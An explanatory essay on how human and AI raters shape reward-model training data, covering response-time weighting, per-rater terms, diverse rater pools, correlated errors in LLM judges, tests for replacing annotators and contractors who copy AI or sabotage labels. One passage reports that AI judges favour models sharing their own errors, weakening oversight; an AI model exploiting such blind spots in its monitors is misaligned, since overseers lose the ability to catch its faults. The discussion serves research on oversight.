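*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response time to estimate how strong each preference is, since raters tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better. Because some people are slower than others at everything, the method ranks each person's choices only against that person's other choices, then trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the quicker ones. In simulations with fast and slow annotators, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as standard training to reach the same accuracy. For language data, the paper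 used agreement between annotators instead of response time, so contested pairs count as weak preferences. A pair on which people hold strong but opposite views would then look the same as one that nobody cares about.

### Adding a term for each rater

Annotator-aware models for ordinary labels often include a number for each person's strictness. That doesn't work for pairwise preferences. If rater j gives every answer a bonus bⱼ, the difference between two scores is

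(r(x, A) + bⱼ) − (r(x, B) + bⱼ) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

and the bonus disappears. A useful rater term has to depend on the answer. The reward model can represent each answer by a list of features φ(x, y), such as its length and format, and give rater j the score

rⱼ(x, y) = (η + δⱼ) · φ(x, y)

where η contains the weights that everyone shares and δⱼ contains that rater's departures from them. Suppose two answers differ only in length, and the shared weight gives the long one an advantage of 0.2. If Mia's personal term adds 1 and Leo's subtracts 1, the model predicts that Mia will choose the long answer 77% of the time and Leo 31%.

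A developer could use these terms to personalise a chat model or remove them to get a shared one. As with other annotator-aware models, the shared weights would still contain any taste common to the whole pool. The evidence for personalised reward models is also limited. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly simulated disagreements, with the researchers deciding what people would disagree about. A model that recovers two invented tastes may have more difficulty with real raters, who have many overlapping reasons for their choices. Most pairs in InstructGPT-style data have only one rater, which makes those reasons even harder to recover.

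### Wider pools of raters

The PRISM dataset, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, contains preferences from many more people. It covers 8,011 conversations that 1,500 participants from 75 countries had with 21 language models, or about five conversations per person, compared with hundreds of tasks for each of InstructGPT's labellers. It includes samples chosen to represent the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States, and it links each rating to the participant's background and stated preferences. Kirk and colleagues encouraged conversations about values and controversial subjects, where they expected people to differ, so the dataset is better suited to studying disagreement than to estimating how often it occurs in everyday use.

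*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. The same project surveyed 15,000 people and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. This limits what a wider pool of raters can achieve, because a rater can't choose an outlook on family life, for example, that neither answer expresses. When the researchers prompted models to produce deliberately different answers, training methods learned varied preferences much better.

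In most RLHF projects, raters choose between answers generated by the developer's model. Recruiting raters across countries can correct an unbalanced pool only if those answers cover the range of what people want.

### Language models as annotators

Language models are fast and cheap, so developers increasingly use them to label data and judge answers. A model that labels an entire dataset is in effect a single annotator. It may be more accurate than most people, but all its labels reflect the same thresholds. As with a human annotator, collecting more labels from the same model reduces random variation but doesn't add another point of view.

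Using several models as raters helps less than using several people if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

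*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. Training a chat model on such a judge's preferences could therefore strengthen habits the chat model and the judge already share, and a related judge would probably not detect this.

AI judges also tend to pick a winner when people disagree about which answer is better. Zhang and colleagues used a common judging prompt to have an AI judge compare pairs of answers from their two datasets, and recorded how often it chose one answer as better.

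| Human ratings | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Raters disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Raters strongly preferred opposite answers | 76.0% | 65.0% |

When raters disagreed about whether a model should comply with a sensitive request or refuse, the judge favoured the answer that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Among refusals, it preferred those that recommended professional help over those that simply declined. For ambiguous questions, an answer that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while a clarifying question averaged 6.94. Each of these preferences is defensible, but a single judge applying them to thousands of comparisons has the same effect as one rater labelling that many.

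### Tests for replacing people

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces the alt-test, a way to decide when a model may replace human annotators. It requires at least three people to label a sample of 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining annotators.

Suppose Ana and Ben call a comment toxic, and Carl and the model disagree about it, with Carl choosing "acceptable" and the model "toxic". When the test leaves out Carl, the model matches both of the others and Carl matches neither, so the model wins. When it leaves out Ana, she and the model each match Ben but not Carl, and a tie counts for both. Over all items, let p be how often the model does at least as well as the person left out, and q how often the person does at least as well as the model.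 The model beats that person if p is significantly greater than

q − ε

where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of a model, which the researchers set at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. If the model beats at least half of the annotators, it passes.

At least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompting. Calderon and colleagues found that, without examples or other special prompting, none of the six beat any of the annotators on MT-Bench, in which experts compared two conversations with chat models. MT-Bench is the closest of the ten tasks to RLHF, but the result is weak evidence against the models because, with only 120 items, it was difficult for any of them to win by a significant margin.

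Calderon and colleagues also prove that for tasks with categorical labels, the ideal model under their measure always gives the majority label. The test therefore favours a model that reproduces the pool's majority view, even if the pool is unrepresentative or most of its annotators share a misunderstanding. The researchers propose a modified version for subjective tasks in which minority opinions matter.

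The alt-test needs annotators who label many of the same items, which large preference projects often lack. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement before and after the replacement. It allows agreement to fall by up to a tenth of the existing disagreement. For example, if human agreement is 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, it can fall by up to 0.04.

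They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%) with standard step-by-step prompting, and in 95 (47%) with each model's best prompting method. The task mattered more than the choice of model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached 0.61.

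One dataset of photographs had independent correct labels, so the test's results could be checked. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This supports using the test for tasks with right answers. For preferences, a pass can mean very little, because a model that answers at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs were below that level.

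A model can also pass by matching the larger groups in a pool. On the chatbot safety ratings in DICES-350, four models passed when the researchers compared them with annotators drawn from the whole pool. When the researchers tested the models against each of 13 demographic groups separately, three failed for Latinx annotators, and only one passed for every group. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend testing models against each group whose views a project needs to represent. Neither version of the test can detect errors that the model shares with the annotators.

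Both tests also compare the model with one annotator at a time, while people still supply the other labels. Passing shows that the model can be an acceptable third member of a panel with two people. If a project then uses the model for every label, it loses those two people's labels and any differences between them.

### Human raters who use AI

A large human pool can also become less varied if its members use the same language model. Cox (2026) first reported that contractors at OpenAI's suppliers were using AI for their work, in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by 404 Media on 22 September. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three contractors said that employers had dismissed people for using AI. One admitted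 using it and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work.

Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor, a company that supplies people for AI training. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using them. The instructions for contractors who review other people's work prohibit AI detectors as unreliable, along with any use of AI by the reviewers themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work. They could therefore suspect people who happen to write that way, and would miss someone who copies only an AI's choice between two answers.

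Even a modest amount of copying could greatly reduce a pool's variety. Suppose 10,000 raters do equal amounts of work, and 1% of them submit the same model's choices. If we count that model as one annotator, the effective number of annotators falls from 10,000 to about 5,000. If 10% do it, the number falls to about 99. This calculation assumes that these raters all use the same model and accept all its choices. The true share of raters who copy is unknown. One contractor told Cox that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which is too vague for an estimate.

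If that model is a version of ChatGPT, OpenAI would be paying people for independent opinions but getting its own model's judgements. This would be hard to detect with the usual measures of agreement between raters, because raters who copy the same model agree with one another.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Random choices mainly weaken the signal in the data. Deliberately bad choices push the reward model toward preferring worse answers, though one person among hundreds would have little effect unless they did an unusually large share of the work.

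### What laboratories disclose

Outsiders can't check how work is divided among current raters as easily as they could for the early models. The 2021 and 2022 papers gave the number of contractors, the companies that supplied them and how often they agreed, and Nakano and colleagues also reported the share of the five busiest. OpenAI withheld details of how it had built its datasets from its GPT-4 technical report (2023), citing competition and safety. The figure of more than ten thousand contractors comes from a document that Cox obtained, not from a company publication.

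A head count of that size suggests that OpenAI's feedback no longer depends on forty people, but the total can include many who each did only a few tasks. It also covers contractors with different jobs, so a specialised task such as judging medical answers may still have a small pool of raters. To assess the risk of rater bias, outsiders would need to know how many raters did each kind of task, how much of the work the busiest raters did, and how much of the feedback came from AI. Laboratories could publish these figures without identifying anyone.
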